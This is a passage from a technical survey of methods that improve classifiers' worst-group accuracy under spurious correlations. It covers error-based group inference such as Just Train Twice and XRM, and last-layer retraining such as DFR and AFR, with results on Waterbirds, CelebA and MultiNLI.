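$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

Here *f_B* is the biased network and *f_D* is the debiased one. A counterexample with a loss of 4 under *f_B* and 1 under *f_D* gets a weight of 0.8, while a majority example with losses of 0.02 and 0.2 gets 0.09.

With 99% of digits in their usual colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on colour-neutral test images from 50.3% to 74.0%, compared with 71.3% for Group DRO. Replacing GCE with ordinary cross-entropy in the biased network reduced accuracy to 49.9%, so the method depends on keeping that network biased. In CelebA, accuracy on counterexamples rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, just below Group DRO's 83.4%. These comparisons somewhat favour Learning from Failure because the figures average over groups, whereas Group DRO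 optimises for the worst one. Liu and colleagues measured the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 78.0%, only 5.4 points above ERM.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice separates the two jobs that Learning from Failure does at once. It uses an ordinary loss throughout and relies on early stopping to keep the identifier biased:

1. Train the identifier with ERM for *T* epochs, and stop before it fits the counterexamples.
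2. Collect every training example that it misclassifies into an error set *E*.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in *E* and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final model on this set with ERM, starting again from the original pretrained weights.

Suppose the error set for Waterbirds holds 200 of the 240 minority images and 100 of the 4,555 majority images, and λ is 20. Counting copies, the new training set contains 200 × 20 + 40 = 4,040 minority images and 100 × 20 + 4,455 = 6,455 majority images. The minority share rises from 5% to about 38%, even though a third of the error set is majority images and the identifier missed 40 minority images.

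The best settings vary widely between datasets. Liu and colleagues found that 60 epochs and a weight of 100 worked best for Waterbirds, one epoch and a weight of 50 for CelebA, and two epochs and a weight of 6 for both text datasets. They also tried updating the error set during the second run, using the final model's mistakes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50. They don't know why a stable error set matters so much.

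### What the error set contains

The actual Waterbirds error set is much less pure than the one in the example. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group is in the error set, and multiplying that figure by the group's share of the training set gives its approximate share of the errors.

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 1.2% | 19% |
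| Landbirds on water (minority) | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 22.0% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 73.0% | 1% |

The set holds roughly 257 images. It includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land but misses most of the landbirds on water. More than half of its images are of waterbirds on their usual background. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, because waterbirds of any kind make up only 23% of the training images. Even so, the weight of 100 raises the minority share of the training data to about 39%.

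The majority images in the error set help the method. Removing the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues used the group labels to give extra weight to only the true counterexamples, they got 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below Just Train Twice on both. So part of the method's success comes from rebalancing the classes. The choice of individual images mattered less, since replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

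CivilComments is a more extreme case. Toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, while non-toxic comments are at most 0.09 times as common. The identifier has in effect selected the rare class. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes works about as well as Group DRO on this dataset, so the result is weak evidence that the identifier found a spurious feature.

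### Clusters in feature space

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that looks for subgroups within a class using a network's features, its internal representations of the examples. If the network performs worse on one subgroup than on another, its features must separate the two to some degree, since its predictions depend only on those features. Clustering examples by their features may therefore recover the subgroups without group labels.

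GEORGE first trains an ordinary network and takes each image's features from just before the final layer. It compresses these features to a few dimensions and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which are the most likely to be minority groups, so Sohoni and colleagues divide the data more finely and filter out clusters that aren't cohesive. Each cluster becomes a pseudo-group, a group inferred by an algorithm, and Group DRO trains a new network on the pseudo-groups. GEORGE also uses them in place of group labels to choose among versions of the final model.

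In Waterbirds, one cluster contained about 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up only about 19% of the cluster. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, it rose only from 40.3% to 53.7% because of the features used for clustering. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a large pretrained image model instead, the share of blond men in the relevant cluster rose from about 14% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that Group DRO achieved with true group labels. The pretrained features did worse than the original ones on the other three datasets tested.

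Clustering can also find groups that nobody thought to label. In a dataset of skin lesions, 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign images without a patch by whether doctors had needed a biopsy. Retraining on the clusters barely changed performance on the biopsied lesions, but the clusters showed that the overall score overstated the model's reliability on difficult cases.

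### Mistakes on held-out data

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, remove the need for early stopping by judging each image with a network that did not train on it. Cross-risk minimisation (XRM) trains two networks, or twins, as follows:

1. Split the training data at random and give each twin one half.
2. At every step, use each twin to predict the labels of the other twin's images.
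3. When a prediction disagrees with an image's current label, change the label to the predicted class with a probability that grows with the prediction's confidence.
4. After training, restore the original labels and mark an example as a counterexample if either twin misclassifies it.

If the predicted class has probability *p* and there are *C* classes, the chance of changing the label is

$$\left(p-\frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

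With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time, and one made with 60% confidence changes it 20% of the time. Few labels change at the start of training because predictions are close to chance.

Twins trained without label changes would leave many counterexamples unmarked, because ERM gets about 62% of the worst Waterbirds group right even on new images. With label changes, if one twin confidently predicts "waterbird" for a landbird on water, the other twin learns the same mistake from the changed label. The labels gradually come to describe the background, and the twins rely on it more. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that leave the most changed labels at the end, which requires no group labels.

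Combining the marks with the classes gives pseudo-groups for the training and validation data. Group DRO with these pseudo-groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.5% with human group labels. The corresponding figures were 72.1% and 73.4% on MultiNLI, and 72.2% and 73.8% on CivilComments. Subsampling with the same pseudo-groups was less reliable, reaching 77.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% with human labels, and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1%.

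The largest gain came on coloured digits, where Group DRO scored 69.7% with the pseudo-groups and 10.1% with the dataset's own groups. Colour is spurious in that dataset and easier to learn than shape, which is the situation XRM assumes. On a dataset like MCOLOR, where colour is the core feature, the twins would presumably still learn colour, and XRM would mark the wrong examples.

### Comparing two datasets

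Group inference via data comparison (GIC) uses a second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier to predict the spurious feature itself, although no example has a label for it. Its output ŝ should be strongly related to the class *y* in the training data, and that relation should change in the comparison data. The objective has one term for each requirement:

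$$\max\ I(y;\hat{s})+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{train}}(y\mid\hat{s})\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{comp}}(y\mid\hat{s})\big)$$

The mutual information *I* measures how much information ŝ gives about the class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and γ sets the balance between the terms.

The Waterbirds validation set, with its evenly split backgrounds, can serve as comparison data. If ŝ follows the background, an image with ŝ = "water" shows a waterbird 85% of the time in the training set and 22% of the time in the validation set, so the second term is large. If ŝ follows the bird, it agrees with the class in both datasets and the second term is zero. The objective therefore favours the background even though the bird is the better predictor.

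Comparison data show how the features behave when circumstances change, which is some of the extra information that the theorem of Lin and colleagues requires. The data don't need class labels, because Han and Zou derive a version of the objective that uses the images' features instead. Han and Zou also suggest that a developer could make a comparison set by resampling the training data unevenly. A resample contains no new information, though, so the resampling rule would have to supply the missing assumption. They report that GIC finds groups more accurately than earlier methods and can be nearly as accurate as training with true group labels.

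### Methods from 2026

Early-stopped identifiers work only for a short period, before the network fits all the training data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for a signal after convergence instead. A converged network classifies most images by a shared rule but has memorised the exceptions individually, so its predictions on those exceptions should change more easily when the image is perturbed. Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image and recorded whether the predicted class changed. It changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

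Because the majority groups are large, 293 of the 462 flagged images still belong to them. Kumar forms four pseudo-groups by combining the class with the blur test result, then retrains with equal sampling from each. By the counts above, this raises the minority share of the training samples to about 22%, compared with 50% under true group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% under true group labels.

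These results come from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other blur strengths. The blur also suits Waterbirds particularly well because it destroys fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour. It may hide the bird and leave the background, so predictions would change wherever the bird and background indicate different labels. If the spurious feature were small, such as a metal token in an X-ray, the same blur might remove the token and keep the lungs.

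*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the training images by features from a pretrained encoder and fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images in the style of each cluster. It then generates as many synthetic images as there are real ones, overrepresenting small clusters, and trains an ordinary classifier on both sets. Finally, it refits the classifier's last layer on another synthetic set balanced across clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA.

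New images add variety, so a model is less likely to memorise them than extra copies of the 56 waterbirds on land. But SAGE also relies on what its encoder and generator learned from their own training data, so its results don't show how much a developer could infer from the benchmark images alone. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some small clusters may reflect pose or lighting rather than a spurious feature.

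Garg and colleagues build the groups into the classifier. Their neural classification tree starts with one output per class. After a round of training, it splits each output into an "easy" branch for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. The next round trains the network to predict both class and branch, and further splits can follow. For a new image, the highest output gives the class, and its branch suggests whether the image is an easy or hard example. The hard branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men in CelebA.

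To motivate separate branches, Garg and colleagues analyse a model with a core feature of strength μ_c and a spurious one of strength μ_s. If easy and hard examples each have their own classifier, the worst-case error is lower than with any single classifier by

$$\Delta=\Phi(-\mu_c)-\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\mu_s^2+\mu_c^2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For μ_s = 2 and μ_c = 1, the gap is 14.6 points. The gain comes from using the spurious feature in opposite directions in the two branches, so it depends on sending new images to the right branch. The tree has to do this without knowing whether its first answer was correct. Garg and colleagues say that its worst-group accuracy matches or approaches that of the best existing methods.

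### Worst-group accuracy beside each study's own baselines

The table gives worst-group accuracies for the methods above that have comparable figures. "Labelled" means Group DRO with true group labels, except for Kumar, who used balanced sampling. The labelled Waterbirds figure for GEORGE is the one Garg and colleagues quote.

| Method | Group labels for choosing settings? | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: method | Waterbirds: labelled | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: method | CelebA: labelled |
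|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Yes | 72.6% | 78.0% | 91.4% | 47.2% | 77.2% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| GEORGE | No | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| XRM with Group DRO | No | 66.4% | 88.1% | 86.5% | 54.3% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| Perturbation sensitivity | No | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% | – | – | – |
| SAGE | No | 73.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% | 44.6% | 85.7% | 88.9% |

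The Waterbirds baselines range from 57.3% to 73.2%, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. XRM appears to beat human labels on Waterbirds, but the human-label result it is compared with is about five points lower than the one in the Just Train Twice study. SAGE nearly matches Group DRO, but refitting the last layer with true group labels reached 92.9% in the same comparison.

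### Hard and mislabelled examples

An identifier may misclassify an image because it is a counterexample, but also because the picture is unusual or the label is wrong. Several of these methods use tools that researchers developed to cope with wrong labels. Generalised cross-entropy was one. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, the explanation is that it fits easy, clean data first and memorises noisy examples slowly. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, borrow another tool. They give each training example its own adjustable variable *b_i* and add it to the network's output during training:

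$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\ y_i\big)$$

If the network is slow to learn an example, *b_i* can account for the label instead, so the network never has to learn that example. Work on label noise uses this to keep the network from fitting wrong labels. Li and colleagues use it to make the identifier more biased, then give extra weight to the examples the identifier failed to learn. Neither method distinguishes a wrong label from a counterexample, because both contradict the easy pattern.

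Even a small rate of label errors is enough to cause trouble. If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong at random and the identifier used only the background, its errors would include about 228 counterexamples with correct labels and 228 majority images with wrong ones. Giving these errors a weight of 20 would raise the share of wrong labels in the training data from 5% to about 34%.

Kumar argues that flagging majority images does little harm, since the final model only trains on them more often. That is reasonable when the images are labelled correctly, and the experiments with waterbirds on water suggest that flagging them can even help. But if an image is mislabelled, the final model trains on the wrong answer each time the image comes up.

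### Sensitivity to the stopping epoch

Just Train Twice needs an identifier that has learned the backgrounds but not yet the exceptions. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied the length of the first run from 20 to 100 epochs and found high worst-group accuracy between 40 and 60. Accuracy fell outside that range because the errors became less informative. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that earlier group-discovery methods reached 79% on Waterbirds with exact early stopping and 68% without it, which is not far above ERM.

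Developers usually use validation group labels to choose the stopping epoch. XRM and perturbation sensitivity don't require one, but they have other settings. XRM has a rule for choosing its settings. Kumar fixed the width of the blur at about a tenth of the image, which worked on Waterbirds but may not suit other data.

### Benchmarks with stronger bias than real data

In Waterbirds, every image has a background that points to one class or the other. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real datasets are rarely like this. They measure a correlation in two ways. The magnitude for one value *a* of the spurious feature is the divergence between the overall class distribution and the distribution among examples with that value:

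$$\rho^*_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y\mid a)\big)$$

The prevalence is the share of examples whose value has a magnitude above some threshold. In the Waterbirds training set, the magnitude is 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land (using natural logarithms). At a threshold of 0.1, both values count as biased, so the prevalence is 1.

Kuang and colleagues compared such benchmarks with COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for people convicted of crimes. At the same threshold, the prevalence was 0.08 for skateboards and gender in COCO and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS. A skateboard in a photograph suggests that the person is male, but most photographs have no skateboard, and its absence reveals almost nothing about the person's gender. They also proved that both values of a two-valued feature can be strongly biased only if the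 feature and the class occur in nearly matching proportions. Benchmark designers can arrange this, but it's unusual in naturally occurring data.

When fewer examples contain the spurious cue, counterexamples make up a smaller share of the identifier's errors. Suppose 10% of examples contain a cue that matches the class 95% of the time. Counterexamples, where the cue and the class disagree, are then 0.5% of the data. If the identifier departs from the cue at a rate of ε = 0.02 and also misclassifies 2% of the examples without a cue, counterexamples make up about 20% of its errors, compared with 72% when every example has a cue. The 20% estimate is generous, because an identifier that classified the other 90% of examples so well would have learned the core feature.

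Kuang and colleagues found that existing methods that work without labels for the spurious feature failed on these more realistic distributions, and they attribute this to the methods' reliance on that feature being common. The results of Just Train Twice on MultiNLI fit this explanation. Few MultiNLI sentence pairs contain negation, the spurious feature, and the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points on MultiNLI, a third of its gain on Waterbirds.

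## Retraining only the last layer

Just Train Twice starts its final model from the original pretrained weights, so it discards what the first model learned. In the experiments in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), however, networks trained with ERM had usually learned both the core feature and the spurious one, but gave the core feature too little weight. The paper's method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), therefore keeps the trained network and refits only its final layer, using data in which every group is the same size.

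A classification network has two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The final linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. Imagine a network with only two features, z_c for the bird and z_s for the background, each equal to +1 for water and −1 for land. Its score for "waterbird" is

$$w_c z_c+w_s z_s$$

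With w_c = 1 and w_s = 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Setting w_s to 0 corrects the errors in both minority groups without changing the features. If the background is unrelated to the class in the refitting data, w_s = 0 is also the best fit.

### What ERM networks learn

Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each version and tested each one on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

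| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without counterexamples did very badly on ordinary images, but it recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did when the backgrounds were removed. A network can learn both features from training data without counterexamples, even though such data can't show which feature is core. Someone can then supply that information when refitting the last layer.

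The ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so some of its bird features may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which was the spurious feature, and a harder picture in the bottom half, which was the core feature. Shah and colleagues had used the same kind of image to show that networks rely entirely on the simpler half. When the two halves always matched in training, the new networks also relied only on the digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%.

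Kirichenko and colleagues then froze these networks and fitted a new linear classifier to their features, using group-balanced data. When the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, the new classifier reached high worst-group accuracy, although the network had never trained on a mismatched pair. It failed when the bottom half was a car or a truck. When 1% or 5% of the network's training images were mismatched, however, it did nearly as well on vehicles as a network trained on the core feature alone. Refitting the last layer can therefore fail when the core feature is much harder than the spurious one and the network's training data contain no counterexamples.

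### Deep Feature Reweighting

DFR has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set with ERM.
2. From a group-labelled validation set, take every example of the smallest group and equally many from each other group.
3. Compute the frozen network's features for these examples.
4. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression, with an ℓ₁ penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

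A balanced Waterbirds subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a last layer trained without a penalty could easily overfit. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% on the same datasets. DFR uses no group labels on the training set, but it uses those on the validation set to fit the last layer and choose the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer who has such labels for tuning should train on them too.

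Refitting can't add features that the network lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which relies more on texture than on shape. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, its prediction matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on stylised photographs, from which style transfer had removed the original texture, raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the stylised photographs gave 81.4%. The refit also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%, although refitting on a mixture of ordinary and stylised photographs avoided most of that loss.

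### Weighting examples instead of balancing groups

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) replaces DFR's balanced data with weights based on the network's own errors. It trains a network with ERM on a random 80% of the training data, then refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example *i* gets the weight

$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma p_i)$$

where *p_i* is the probability that the network gives to the true class. The factor β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, which corrects for class imbalance. The setting γ controls how much extra weight poorly predicted examples get.

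At γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.10 has an exponential factor of e^−0.4 = 0.670, and one with *p* = 0.99 has e^−3.96 = 0.019. Within the same class, the first weighs about 35 times as much as the second. The examples must be ones the network did not train on, because *p* is close to 1 for nearly all its training images, so their weights would hardly differ.

In Waterbirds, only about 11 of the roughly 959 images in the held-out 20% are waterbirds on land. At γ = 4.4, each group receives between 15% and 31% of the total weight, so those 11 images carry at least 15% of it. To limit overfitting, AFR penalises moving the last layer's weights away from their original values. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI. On chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%.

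AFR fits the last layer without group labels but uses validation group labels to choose γ, the penalty and the stopping point. A few labels may be enough for this. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, AFR achieved almost its full improvement on Waterbirds with five labelled validation images, while DFR overfitted the same five and did worse than ERM. Five images are too few to measure accuracy in four groups with any precision, so the result mainly reflects how little AFR depends on its settings. Every value of γ tried from 0 to 30 beat ERM on Waterbirds.

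Such weights can't balance the groups in CelebA. Blond men are the worst group and blond women the second worst, but there are about 16 times as many blond women. A large γ therefore gives most of the extra weight to blond women, and accuracy on women who aren't blond falls. A neural network trained in the same study to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels couldn't balance the groups either. Refitting on the same images with true group-balanced weights reached 86%, four points above AFR. The features were therefore good enough for a better result, but the predictions didn't contain enough information to find the groups.

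### Selecting examples by disagreement

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, first tried an even simpler approach, refitting the last layer on held-out data with equally many examples from each class. This uses no group labels, even for choosing settings. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing. It did worse where the groups within a class were very unequal in size. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for their version of DFR.

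Their second method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), looks for a smaller and better-balanced set of examples. The best version works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM and save a copy from early in training.
2. Run the early and final versions on held-out examples without class labels.
3. Select examples on which their predictions disagree.
4. Obtain class labels for the selected examples and fine-tune the last layer on them.

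Suppose the early version relies mostly on the background and the final version has learned something about the birds. Both classify a waterbird on water correctly, but they may disagree about a waterbird on land. Comparing the two predictions requires no class label, whereas Just Train Twice needs the label to find an error. SELF used as few as 20 class labels, and always less than 3% of those available in the held-out set.

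SELF also worked well on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy started high and fell during training, so the early version was the less biased one. Disagreement between the early and final versions can therefore mark minority examples whether the network is learning to classify them or getting worse at it. SELF reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. It uses group labels only to choose settings, and 1% of the usual validation labels was enough.

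### Searching the features for shortcuts

Two methods from 2025 look for the spurious feature inside the network's features. Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe*, start from the images that a network assigns to the same class, rightly or wrongly. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on water may both come out as "waterbird", and what they have in common is the water. The method has three steps:

1. For each class, collect held-out images that the network correctly or incorrectly assigns to it.
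2. Learn a small set of directions in feature space that is enough, on its own, to produce the same predictions.
3. Refit the last layer to classify the full features correctly while doing badly on the part that lies along those directions.

If the directions are the columns of a matrix *A*, the part of a feature vector *z* that lies along them is

$$A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top z$$

Step 3 minimises the ratio of the loss on the full features to the loss on this part. Step 2 lowers the loss on this part and step 3 raises it, but the directions stay fixed during the refit, so the two optimisers don't compete as they would in adversarial optimisation.

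ShortcutProbe uses no group labels at any stage. It refits on half of the validation set and chooses settings by worst-class accuracy on the other half. On CelebA it reached 83.4%, compared with 77.8% for AFR and 72.2% for DFR with class labels in place of group labels. However, part of the benefit may not come from finding the right directions. In a test on chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues found that even a term based on random directions improved worst-group accuracy over refitting with no such term.

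*Let Samples Speak* uses distances between features. For each class, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compute the average of the features, called the centroid. If an example lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own, they treat it as a minority example. Their theory describes a simple model with two classes, a core feature of strength 1 and a spurious feature of strength *B* that matches the class in a share ρ of the examples. The distances separate the groups exactly when

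$$B^2(2\rho-1)>1$$

*B* has to exceed 1.05 at ρ = 0.95 and 2.24 at ρ = 0.60. When the spurious feature is weaker than the threshold for a given ρ, the method can't find the minority group, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

They average the centres of the two inferred groups with equal weight, so that the majority doesn't dominate. They then learn a transformation that rescales each feature separately to bring every example close to this balanced centre. A feature that differs between the groups, such as one for the background, shrinks towards a constant, while a core feature should be preserved. Finally, they train a new last layer on the transformed features, drawing equally from the two groups.

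Li and colleagues use no group labels and report worst-group accuracies of 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 73.1% on MultiNLI. They also swapped the features in CelebA, making gender the target and hair colour the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 90.6% to 92.4%. The gain is small, but EIIL had greatly reduced performance in a similar swap with coloured digits. Their comparison table wrongly lists Just Train Twice and AFR as using no validation group labels.

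### Using class names

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapts last-layer training to foundation models such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. The method freezes the encoders and trains only linear classifiers on the image vectors, so it adjusts less than 0.01% of the model's parameters.

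The first step, "project", makes a biased classifier by removing information about the class. It encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class, puts the resulting vectors in the rows of a matrix *Z*, and removes those directions from every image vector *x*:

$$\Pi x,\qquad \Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$$

A classifier trained on what remains has less information about the bird and has to rely more on the background. For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues prove that the spurious feature's weight changes from γ to

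$$\gamma'=\gamma+\frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}$$

Here *r_s* is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining core features can't explain, and *r_o* is the corresponding part of the core information that the projection removed. If these are positively correlated, as water and waterbirds are, the weight increases. (This γ is unrelated to the setting in AFR.)

The pseudo-groups come from the biased classifier's errors, as in Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, the biased classifier flagged 80.4% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up 44.3% of the images it flagged. Just Train Twice flagged 78.6% of them, but they made up only 24.1% of its flagged images.

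In the "probe" step, a new linear classifier learns to predict each image's pseudo-group. During training, the method adds the logarithm of each group's share of the data to that group's score. A group with 1% of the data gets −4.6 and one with 70% gets −0.4, so the classifier has to learn a higher score for the rare group to compensate. The method drops these adjustments at test time, so rare groups are no longer at a disadvantage. The "aggregate" step sums the weights of the groups in each class, giving an ordinary classifier with one output per class.

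Project-Probe-Aggregate needs no group labels for training, but it does use the class names. In the earlier example, where the data had no counterexamples, naming birds and naming backgrounds differed only in their class names, so this method can treat the two tasks differently. The extra information comes from CLIP's training on captions, so the method depends on how well CLIP represents the classes, which may be a problem for specialised medical categories.

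### How much the label-free results show

The table gives worst-group accuracies from the original studies. CivilComments is missing because the studies do not all use the same version.

| Method | Group labels for refitting? | Group labels for choosing settings? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Yes, from the validation set | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| AFR | No | Yes | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
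| Class-balanced refitting | No | No | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| SELF | No | Yes | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | No | No | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | No | No | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% |

The Waterbirds column is misleading because every method except AFR used the Waterbirds validation set for its adjustment, and the evenly split backgrounds in that set help even a method that has no group information. When Zheng and colleagues used Waterbirds training images instead, ShortcutProbe barely improved on ERM. *Let Samples Speak* also has a condition that no value of *B* satisfies if its centroids come from the validation images, because ρ is 0.5 there. The CelebA results are better evidence, since the validation set is about as skewed as the training set. On CelebA, every method that refits without group labels falls at least four points short of DFR.

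### Why refitting helps

LaBonte and colleagues had also reported a "free lunch" from splitting the training data in two, training a network on one part and refitting its last layer on the other with class balancing. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced ERM on all the data, even though both parts had the same group imbalance. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later tested one explanation for this gain, rejected it and found support for another.

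The rejected explanation starts from neural collapse, a state late in training in which the features of all images in a class converge to a single point. Majority examples would largely determine where that point lies, so the last layer would favour them. Held-out features would not have collapsed, and refitting the last layer on them might produce the widest-margin boundary, which can be fairer to small groups.

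The measurements did not fit this account. Features had not collapsed on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. The refitted layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin was also only weakly correlated with its test accuracy at best, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments.

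Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and the held-out data, keeping the amounts of data fixed. Refitting generally beat ERM only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data, and it did worse when the ratio was lower. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which fits the earlier finding that strict balancing is too severe for that dataset. Without class balancing, refitting gave no clear gain on any benchmark at its ordinary level of imbalance.

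On this account, the "free lunch" had two sources. On CelebA and CivilComments, the baselines were weak because the researchers had balanced the classes by repeating examples, which can make ERM's worst-group accuracy collapse during training. On Waterbirds, they had refit the last layer on the balanced validation images. AFR works because its weights effectively make the held-out data more balanced, and at γ = 0 it reduces to class balancing.

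These results don't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues. Refitting on balanced data still depends on the network having learned the core feature, and Hill and colleagues say there is no substantial theory of why networks learn it. They do reject the idea that refitting itself removes bias. They expect DFR, which balances the groups exactly, to be roughly the upper limit for last-layer methods without group labels. Refitting has one practical advantage over balancing the data for ERM. Because the features stay fixed, it avoids the collapse that repeated examples can cause, and when applied to a poorly balanced ERM model, it recovered the accuracy of the best-balanced one.

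### Reliance that remains

A model can have high worst-group accuracy and still use the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

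| Group | ERM accuracy | DFR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that did worst under ERM. After refitting, accuracy is lowest on benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rises only to 77.7%.

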